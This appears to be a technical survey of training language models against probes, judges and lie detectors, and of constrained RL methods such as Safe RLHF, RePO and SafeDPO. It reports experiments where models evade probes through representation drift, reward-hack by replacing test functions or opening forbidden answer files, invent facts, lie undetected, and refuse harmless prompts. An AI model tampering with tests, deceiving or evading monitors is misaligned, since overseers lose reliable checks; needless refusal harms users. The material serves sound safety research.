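In an experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals. One method put a probe's score in the loss. Another computed a reward from a frozen copy, using the average difference between its activations on harmful and safe answers. An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table also gives the original probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. Each cell gives Mistral's result, then Llama's:

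| Method | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70, 0.71 | 98%, 98% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Probe score in the loss | 0.16, 0.19 | 98%, 90% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.01 | 80%, 86% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The loss term made the models much less harmful, so it did more than hide the behaviour from the probe, but the probe worked less well afterwards. The frozen-copy reward reduced harmfulness further and left the original probe working almost as well as before, although the models refused more safe requests.

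These methods differed in other ways besides where they put the score, but other runs isolate the effect of the gradient. The same probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 when used as a reward, but had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 after 50 updates with gradients through it. After the original probe failed, a new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. Each setting used one random seed.

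A penalty on the presence of a concept can also discourage the model from recognising harm, which it needs to do in order to refuse. Fel and colleagues therefore tested a loss term on how much the output depends on the concept. For an output score $f$, activation $z$ and concept direction $v$, their most successful version penalised

$$\left(\langle\nabla_z f,v\rangle\,\langle z,v\rangle\right)^2.$$

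They applied the penalty to OLMo 3 7B during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling new ones from the model. DPO had made the model more likely to abandon an answer when a user challenged it. The penalty kept this tendency near its earlier level while preserving most of the gains from DPO. It did better than preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training so that training is less likely to build it into the weights. The original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931.

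### The argument for keeping detectors out of training

A detector that was not used in training can provide independent evidence about the finished model. But if the model was trained to lower the detector's score, a low score may mean that the model behaves well or that the detector no longer works. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz later called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on final outputs.

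Supporters of research in this area reply that all training uses some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Experiments can answer whether internal measures are especially fragile. Such measures may also help when outputs give too little information, for example when a designer wants a model to behave well for the right reason and not because it has recognised a test. Supporters also point out that one probe's failure doesn't mean every detector has failed, and that no one has yet shown detectors to be dependable as final tests.

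They also argue that if a model can do its task well without the unwanted behaviour, a detector only has to make evasion harder than the good alternative. But if the behaviour is the only way to earn the reward, the detector must withstand much more pressure. This agrees with the linear model, where the encoding came back only if the feature was useful.

How often the coding assistant already tampers also matters. Suppose a detector flags 90% of tampered attempts and 5% of honest ones, and honest repairs work 40% of the time. If the assistant tampers in half its attempts, about 79% of the unflagged successes are honest, so training mostly reinforces honest work. If it tampers in 95% of attempts, only 17% of the unflagged successes are honest. A detector can therefore do more good early in training than after the shortcut has become common.

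Critics answer that developers under commercial pressure may adopt the method before anyone knows whether it is safe, and would then have no trustworthy detector to reveal the mistake. Even some supporters worry that regularly retraining the probe could push the model towards representations that no probe can read. In the harmfulness experiment, a new linear probe still worked after the model had been trained for 50 updates against a continually retrained probe, but the concern is about longer runs.

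*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the objection for ordinary language models but suggests that another design might avoid it. It distinguishes beliefs, which represent what is happening, from desires, which score plans as good or bad. In the proposed design, a detector reads the beliefs and helps determine the reward. The reward updates only the desires, and predictive learning updates the beliefs separately, so no gradient from the reward directly trains the beliefs to evade the detector. Language models usually lack this separation because the same parameters both represent what is happening and score plans.

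Byrnes qualified this argument in a correction dated 13 February 2026. If the system happens to try a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will still make that plan more common. A partly successful plan could also earn some reward and lead the system towards a more successful one. Byrnes still considers the design more promising because the reward cannot directly create new beliefs to support such a plan.

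Having the detector read a frozen copy of the network provides part of this separation, because training on the reward doesn't change that copy. The same weakness remains, because training can still reinforce any harmful response that the detector misses.

### Reward penalties can shift representations too

The simple gradient argument suggests that a reward penalty should leave the representation alone, since it supplies no gradient through the probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that it can still change the representation. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments:

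| Environment | Reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing all tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 for matching a physician's answer, or 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's suggestion | Agreeing with a patient who is wrong |
| Biography | Correctness, writing quality and detail, with detail counted twice | Inventing facts |

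They ran each configuration with ten random seeds, for 400 steps in coding and medical chat and 200 in biography. The model wrote no separate reasoning. One detector was a probe trained on data from other tasks, with its threshold set to flag 5% of honest responses in its validation data. The other was a judge based on the larger model Qwen3 235B. The standard penalty in the coding environment equaled the reward for passing the tests.

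Without a detector, the model learned the coding shortcut in all ten runs. With the standard penalty from either the probe or the judge, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

Wong and colleagues tested whether the representation had changed by running the probe on the same responses twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. They called the difference *representation drift*. Under the standard probe penalty, the trained model's scores were 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model first learned shortcuts whose text the probe already scored low, and the drift came after hacking had become common.

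They do not fully explain how this happens. One plausible reason is that the same parameters produce both the tokens and the activations, so an update that favours low-scoring responses can also change how the model represents them. The drift was strongest at layer 22, the layer the probe read, and also appeared at layer 18. It was absent at layer 9 and slightly positive in later layers.

Drift can occur even when the penalty seems to work. In one run with a low threshold, the model never learned the shortcut. The probe flagged about 60% of the model's honest responses at first, but almost none by step 400. Its detection rate on known hacks had also fallen from 89% to 48%, a loss that a designer could not have seen from the model's behaviour alone.

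Fel and colleagues saw a smaller effect in an experiment with Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a file that contained part of the answer. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Probe-based penalties nearly eliminated the behaviour, whether or not gradients passed through the probe. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150 when gradients passed through it, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 when they did not.

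The two studies used different models, tasks and probes, so their effect sizes are hard to compare. But in the puzzle runs the model stopped using the shortcut within about ten updates, while the shortcut persisted in most of Wong and colleagues' coding runs. A penalty may damage a probe less when the model quickly finds an honest way to earn the reward.

### The strength and form of the penalty

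Wong and colleagues varied the detector's threshold and tested penalty weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct solution. They also compared a fixed penalty for scores above the threshold, a penalty proportional to the score, and dropping the flagged samples.

Penalties that were too small or too infrequent did not stop the shortcut. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but also tended to cause more drift in the probe's scores. The penalty's early share of the reward correlated with the hacking rate at −0.65 and, more weakly, with the change in probe scores at −0.24.

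At the strongest setting, a proportional penalty at twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs failed in a different way. They *degenerated*, meaning that the model stopped producing useful answers. The penalty was so large that a worthless response could receive more reward than a serious attempt. Average drift in the runs that collapsed against probes was −0.62, much larger in magnitude than in the standard runs. Across the study, 12 of 670 runs degenerated, two of them in experiments that gave partial credit for passing some tests.

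Wong and colleagues counted degenerated runs as hacking, because counting only hacks would make this collapse look like a success. They classed a run as degenerated if its rate of correct answers fell below half the original model's.

Dropping the samples flagged by a probe prevented representation drift, but it did not reliably prevent hacking. Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every successful hack, four of ten runs learned the shortcut. The labels did not count failed attempts to replace the tests, or correct solutions that also replaced them, so these samples stayed in training and could make the shortcut more common. In the puzzle experiment, dropping samples succeeded in only one of three runs.

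A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat the real probe and judge, even where the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a detector's consistent errors but not its random ones.

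More capable judges worked better in training. Four judges had similar accuracy on the researchers' initial benchmark, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of test problems, while the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Giving the judge time to reason improved results with Qwen3 but worsened them with GLM 5.1.

Holding out a second judge may provide less protection than it seems to, because that judge can share the training judge's weaknesses. In three training runs against Qwen3 235B, its accuracy as a judge fell by 43%. Three judges not used in those runs also became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same responses.

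### What better design achieved

Easier training problems gave the model more chances to earn reward without hacking. In the coding environment without a detector, the model hacked in 60% of runs on the easiest dataset and in all runs on the hardest. When hacking did appear on the easiest dataset, it started about 70 steps later. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking, not only delayed it.

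Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with lower detection thresholds in the other two environments. They used a more capable judge, and they dropped samples flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. These are the changes in the hacking rate relative to training without a detector:

| Environment and detector | Standard penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
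| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge version caused no measured drop. In the biography task, the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged, which limited how much changing the weight or threshold could help. Using easier problems and dropping samples slightly worsened the probe's results on this task.

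The improved judge almost eliminated the biography shortcut, but the model was still less accurate than one trained without the loophole. On average, the reference text supported 32% of the model's claims, compared with 49% for the one trained without the loophole and 11% for the one trained with the loophole and no detector.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT to train the model to correct factual errors. One pair of probes found and classified possible false claims in the model's answers. When these probes flagged a claim, the model could keep, withdraw or correct it. Another pair read the frozen copy's activations and rewarded good withdrawals and corrections. Training lasted 360 steps.

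The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but much of that reduction came from steps added when the model was answering questions:

| Source of the reduction | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims on its own | 10 points |
| Inserted corrections improved the rest of the answer | 35 points |
| Corrections and withdrawals fixed individual claims | 13 points |

The system also chose the best of 32 possible corrections each time. Inserted corrections helped the untrained model too, reducing its later hallucinations by 24.9%, according to *Features as Rewards*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the research. The 10-point figure is therefore the best measure of the probe reward's effect on the model's ordinary behaviour. The model made an average of 63.6 factual claims per answer before training and 63.4 after, so it did not achieve that figure by saying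 less.

The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among the 32 corrections, the success rate was almost the same whether the probes were applied to the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. This comparison used one seed, and the researchers caution that more training could change the result.

Goodfire's experiment shows that the probes still worked after training that did not directly reward evading them internally. It does not test Goodfire's conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations, because changes in the trained model's representations could not affect the reward.

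A frozen copy can also help the improvement carry over to a new task. After the arithmetic experiment, Fel and colleagues tested the models on chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts, while the models trained with a probe-based reward each opened it in at most 0.4%. The model trained with a frozen detector solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for models trained on scores from their own activations.

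However, the policy can still learn bad responses that score well when the detector is frozen. In longer runs on harmful requests, the models eventually wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were not useful.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a stronger incentive to deceive. They created about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response, and used a probe on a Llama model's activations to help label them. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, the labels favored an undetected lie over the truth in about 73% of comparisons, and a detected lie over the truth in about 12%.

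Cundy and Gleave trained one group of models with GRPO, using a reward model trained on labelled preference pairs, and another with DPO on the pairs themselves. They used the lie detector only for labelling, so no gradient passed through it. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of responses. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. They attribute much of the difference to exploration, since GRPO samples new responses and can discover which ones earn the highest reward.

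Three models illustrate the pattern:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The KL penalty also affected the deception rate. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of GRPO's responses were undetected lies at KL weights below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as the weight increased. The penalty helped because the reference model was mostly honest. Changing the weight had much less effect with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

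Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, less exploration, strong regularisation towards an honest model and a separate detector for checking the result. The original detector was still somewhat useful after the model trained with GRPO had learned to evade it. Most lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above the truthful responses, so a lower threshold could catch them, though it would also cause more false alarms.

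## Setting a limit on unsafe behaviour

A designer can set a limit on how much unsafe behaviour to accept, and training then adjusts the penalty weight to meet that limit. A designer who sets the weight directly can't tell in advance how often the finished model will still misbehave. The break-even weight for tampering, for example, depended on how often honest repairs worked and how often the check caught a shortcut, and both can change during training.

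### The constrained problem and one round of training

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an ordinary Markov decision process with two additions, a cost for each action and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. Write $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and cost, both discounted. The Lagrangian from the start of the report then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\left(C(\pi)-d\right),\qquad\lambda\ge 0.$$

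Suppose the designer of the coding assistant will accept tampering in 2% of attempts, so $d=0.02$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ currently stands at 0.5. One round of training has four steps:

1. The assistant makes 200 attempts at a batch of bugs, and the software records the reward and cost of each.
2. The software averages the costs. If 16 attempts altered test files, the average is 0.08, which is 0.06 above the limit.
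3. The software updates the policy using the advantage $A_r-\lambda A_c$, with $\lambda$ still at 0.5.
4. The software then updates the multiplier with $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-d))$, where $\hat C$ is the measured average and $\eta$ a step size. With $\eta=5$, $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

In the earlier one-parameter example, tampering became less common only when the weight exceeded 0.6. Step 3 therefore still encourages tampering in this round but discourages it in the next. If the tampering rate later falls to 1%, the multiplier drops by 0.05 each round. Tessler and colleagues update the policy on a faster timescale than the multiplier, so that the policy has largely adapted to each multiplier value before that value changes.

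### What zero duality gap guarantees

The designer must find $\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ without bound drives its score $\mathcal{L}$ to minus infinity, so the maximization rules it out. A policy within the limit has its lowest score at $\lambda=0$, where the score equals its reward.

Training reverses the order by searching first for the best policy at each $\lambda$, then for the $\lambda$ at which that policy's score is lowest. This gives $\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$. This value can't be lower than the best reward within the limit, because the policy that earns that reward scores at least that much at every $\lambda$. It can be higher, and the difference is called the *duality gap*.

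Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit.

Their proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some policy produces it, and that policy's reward and cost are the same weighted average of the two policies' rewards and costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which is enough to make the duality gap zero.

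The theorem covers all possible policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for every policy the network can find one whose action probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total in any state. Paternain and colleagues showed that the value training finds is then too low by at most

$$\left(B_0+\lVert\lambda_\epsilon\rVert_1 B\right)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

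where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the cost at each step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With both bounds and the multiplier equal to 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the error is at most 2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100. They caution that many networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they may not satisfy this condition.

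The convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every value of $\lambda$. Nothing guarantees this for a large network trained by gradient steps.

A small experiment tested what happens when the algorithm doesn't find the best policy exactly. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the researchers found the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the measured gap fell to effectively zero. When they took a single policy gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. The agent still learned to use the safe bridge.

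The gap can also reappear if the designer is unsure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive when a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### A mixture that no fixed weight selects

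Even with no gap, the right multiplier may not identify the right policy. Suppose a bold policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 10, a cautious policy earns 4 at no cost, and the limit is 5. The bold policy exceeds the limit, but choosing between the two at random with equal probability earns 7 at a cost of exactly 5, which is the most any mixture can earn within the limit.

With a fixed weight $\lambda$, the bold policy is worth $10-10\lambda$, the cautious one 4 and the equal mixture $7-5\lambda$:

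| Policy | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Equal mixture | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Cautious | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The bold policy scores higher when the multiplier is below 0.6, and the cautious policy scores higher when it is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6 every mixture of the two has the same score, so maximising the score doesn't single out the equal mixture. But 0.6 is still the correct multiplier. The Lagrangian adds $5\lambda$ to each entry, so the best score at 0.6 is $4+3=7$. This equals the reward of the equal mixture, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem requires.

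The example also shows why the policy class matters. If the designer could deploy only the pure bold or pure cautious policy, the best allowed reward would be 4. The Lagrangian method would still give 7, leaving a gap of 3.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with several steps. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves in each state solves the problem. But a fixed weighted combination of the rewards makes the agent either stay in one region forever or spend half its time at the base, unless both weights equal 1. In that case, every policy earns the same reward, including policies that ignore a region.

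*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that fixed weights can solve such problems the "scalarization fallacy". An unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may need a policy that chooses between actions at random. The paper makes an exception for extreme limits, which matters for safety. If the limit in the bold and cautious example were 0, the cautious policy would be best, and any fixed weight above 0.6 would select it.

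An adaptive multiplier doesn't settle on the mixture either. The bold policy exceeds the limit by 5, so the multiplier rises until the cautious policy scores higher. That policy is 5 below the limit, so the multiplier falls again. If each policy is in use half the time, the average reward and cost over training match the mixture's, but the saved checkpoint may be close to the bold policy, which has twice the allowed cost.

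Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy the multiplier as an input and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the policy's behaviour meets the limit on average over time with probability one. This suits a patrol robot that has to divide its time between places. A chatbot that met its limit by alternating between harmful and harmless periods would be much less acceptable.

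The KL penalty in most language-model training changes this picture, because it gives each weight a single best policy, which is usually random. Treat bold and cautious as two possible responses, and suppose the reference model gives each half the time. With KL weight $\beta$, the best probability of the bold response is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-10\lambda)/\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=1$, fixed weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give bold shares of 73%, 50% and 27%, so a fixed weight can now select the equal mixture. At $\beta=0.1$, weights of 0.59 and 0.61 give the same 73% and 27%, so the designer would have to find the weight to within about 0.01. For language models, the main advantage of an adaptive multiplier is that it searches for this weight during training.

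### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* was the first major application of this method to language models. The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a chat model that answered roughly half of their test prompts harmfully. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they were asked for a single overall preference.

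These judgements trained the separate reward and cost models. A limit needs a cost with a meaningful zero, but rankings only show which answer is worse. The cost model therefore also learned from the safety labels, so that unsafe answers would score above zero and safe ones below it. A model trained on the harmlessness rankings alone matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, and no threshold separated safe answers from unsafe ones.

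In each training step, the software scored sampled answers with both models, used two critics to estimate the advantages, and updated the policy with

$$\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the update from growing with the multiplier. The software also subtracted the KL penalty from the reward and added it to the cost. The combined coefficient on the KL penalty is therefore $(1+\lambda)\beta$ before the division and $\beta$ after it, so the pull towards the reference model is the same for any value of the multiplier.

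The multiplier followed a running average of the cost. Its update was

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\,(\hat C-d),$$

with learning rate $\alpha$. This keeps $\lambda$ positive and makes it move faster when it is already large. At $\alpha=0.04$, an average cost 2 above the limit raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.08, but a multiplier of 4 to 5.5.

The researchers ran the process three times, collecting new answers and training new reward and cost models in each round. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model with adversarial prompts and added the successful attacks to the data.

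According to human labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. Elo ratings, computed from pairwise human preferences, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains reflect the new data and the adversarial prompts as well as the multiplier, so they don't show how much the limit contributed.

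A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the multiplier. The researchers trained models on $r-\nu c$ with seven values of $\nu$ and compared each with Alpaca-7B:

| Fixed weight ν | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Gained helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | Improved both, but by less than the adaptive multiplier |
| 5, 10 and 100 | Gained harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

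The adaptive multiplier therefore beat a coarse search over fixed weights. The search included no value between 2 and 5, and with a KL penalty, a well-chosen fixed weight could in principle produce the same policy. The adaptive multiplier still saves considerable training time, because each fixed weight needs its own run and one round of training took 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

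*Safe RLHF* first states its goal as a cost of at most zero for every answer. It then relaxes this to a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a condition on every possible answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, objected that very safe answers can then offset unsafe ones, a problem they call *safety compensation*. For example, if one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5. This satisfies a limit of zero, so the multiplier falls even though the second answer is still unsafe.

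Whether this can happen depends on the cost measure. The file-comparison script gives only 0 or 1, so no honest attempt can earn a negative cost that offsets a tampered one. A limit of 0.02 on the average cost therefore limits the tampering rate to 2%. All of the tampering could still occur on the hardest bugs, because a limit on the average does not restrict where violations occur.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the alternative from Peng and colleagues, replaces each cost with $\max(C,0)$ before averaging. The two answers now contribute 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5, and the safe one no longer hides the unsafe one. The objective is

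$$\mathbb{E}\left[R-\lambda\max(C,0)\right]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The software divides each batch into safe and unsafe answers. Safe answers receive only the reward advantage, so training does not push them to be safer. Unsafe answers receive the same weighted difference as in Safe RLHF. The software sorts answers by cost rather than cost advantage, because the advantage only compares an answer with the policy's average, and an unsafe answer can still be safer than average.

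The duality theorem no longer applies after this change. It relies on Slater's condition, which fails because a rectified cost is never negative, so no policy can keep its average strictly below a limit of zero. RePO's $\lambda$ is therefore not a true multiplier. It rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer, up to a maximum, and never falls. A language model that samples from its full distribution also cannot meet the literal goal of no unsafe answers, because it gives every sequence of tokens some probability.

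Peng and colleagues tested the objection directly with a model whose average cost was already below zero although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They also compared complete training runs:

| Model | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
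| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The fifth row shows safety compensation clearly. The average cost is almost 7 below zero, but the cost model marks nearly a quarter of the answers as unsafe. RePO also raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01 on Alpaca and 0.16 on Llama, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20.

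The figures in the third column come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal, so they may partly reflect training to satisfy that model. GPT-4 judged answers to a different mix of prompts and rated every model much lower, but it also rated RePO safest. The Llama models are the fairer comparison because they shared the same starting point, whereas the Alpaca baseline was a model that the Safe RLHF team had released.

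### A fixed penalty that switches on at the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025) makes the case for dropping the adaptive multiplier. It argues that the standard method guarantees the limit only on average over training iterations, and that nobody can sensibly average the parameters of a large model to recover the right policy. It proposes a fixed weight on the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit:

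$$\max_\pi\ R(\pi)-\lambda\max\left(C(\pi)-d,\ 0\right).$$

In the bold and cautious example, this penalty selects the mixture that an ordinary fixed weight can't. Let $p$ be the probability of the bold policy. Reward is $4+6p$ and cost is $10p$, so the penalty starts when $p$ exceeds 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the objective rises at a rate of 6 as $p$ increases to 0.5, then falls at a rate of 4. The best value is therefore $p=0.5$, as it is for any $\lambda$ above 0.6.

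In practice, the penalty switches on and off as the average cost of successive batches crosses the limit. With $\lambda=1$, the two pushes balance when the penalty is on in about 60% of batches. The penalty's average weight is therefore about 0.6, equal to the correct multiplier, without any adjustment by the software.

The paper's theorem bounds how far the average cost can exceed the limit. The best policy that respects the limit incurs no penalty. The policy that maximizes the new objective must score at least as well on that objective, so its penalty cannot exceed the extra reward it earns. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, that extra reward is at most $R_{\max}$, so the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the bound doubles.

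As with the duality theorem, this bound holds for the exact optimum, which gradient training may not reach. The researchers also chose a moderate weight by experiment rather than calculating it from the bound.

The method rectifies the average cost rather than each answer's cost, so rectification alone does not remove safety compensation. If two answers have costs of −10 and 5 and the limit is zero, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero, even though the second answer exceeds the limit. The method's new cost model avoids the problem by scoring every answer between 0 and 1, which rules out large negative costs.

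The researchers trained this cost model on 2,500 prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. They argue that the original cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. For example, it marked as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the original cost model classified 94 as safe and the new one classified 786 as safe. Human judges agreed that 714 of those 786 were safe.

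The original model clearly misjudged these answers, which *Safe RLHF* attributes partly to the pairwise rankings. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five safety labels, so the paper argues that the rankings can outweigh the labels. However, its published loss includes both answers' safety labels for every pair, so the label terms grow as quickly as the ranking terms. The difference between the number of pairs and the number of labels therefore does not explain the errors.

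If a cost model marks most safe answers as unsafe, a limit on its average score restricts the wrong behaviour, whichever method enforces the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* changed both the cost model and the penalty, so it is hard to tell which change produced its results. Over 1,172 prompts, human judges gave its answers a win rate against Safe RLHF's of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, the new cost model rated 106 of Certifiable Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. That cost model had also supplied the training signal for Certifiable Safe RLHF, but not for Safe RLHF. A run with the new cost model and an adaptive multiplier would show what the fixed penalty adds.

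### Preference losses without a multiplier

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the multiplier, the reward model and the cost model. It returned to the strict condition that every answer must be safe, and gave unsafe answers a reward of minus infinity. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps its usual exponential form for safe answers and gives unsafe ones zero probability.

This policy doesn't depend on how harmful an unsafe answer is, so training needs only a safety label for each answer. SafeDPO takes ordinary pairs ranked for helpfulness and edits them before training with DPO:

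| Preferred answer | Other answer | Change to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | None |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the two |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard |

For the coding assistant, this would mean swapping the two attempts in each pair where a tampered one was preferred to an honest one. With an optional margin $\Delta$, a low loss requires a wider gap in probability between safe and unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged, although setting it to 50 reduced helpfulness in practice.

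The equivalence requires the reference model to give safe answers at least some minimum probability $\delta$ on every prompt. The proof also shows how large a finite penalty $P$ on each unsafe answer would have to be to keep the unsafe share at or below $\epsilon$:

$$P\ge(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that is safe only 10% of the time, a penalty of 1.91 is enough to keep the unsafe share to one in a thousand. A modest fixed penalty, with an accurate label and a KL term, can therefore come close to a strict ban, at least if training reaches the optimum.

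In a human evaluation, annotators judged two answers to each of 100 questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497. The model before safety training scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. The evidence supports SafeDPO mainly as a simpler way to get results similar to Safe RLHF's.

XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and of truly harmful prompts, showed a larger difference. GPT-5.1 judged the answers:

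| Training method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO with unsafe preferred answers removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing pairs with an unsafe preferred answer helped only a little. Swapping the preference in those pairs adds examples in which the safe answer is preferred, and this seems to account for much of SafeDPO's advantage. However, SafeDPO also led to about four times as many refusals of harmless prompts as Safe RLHF.

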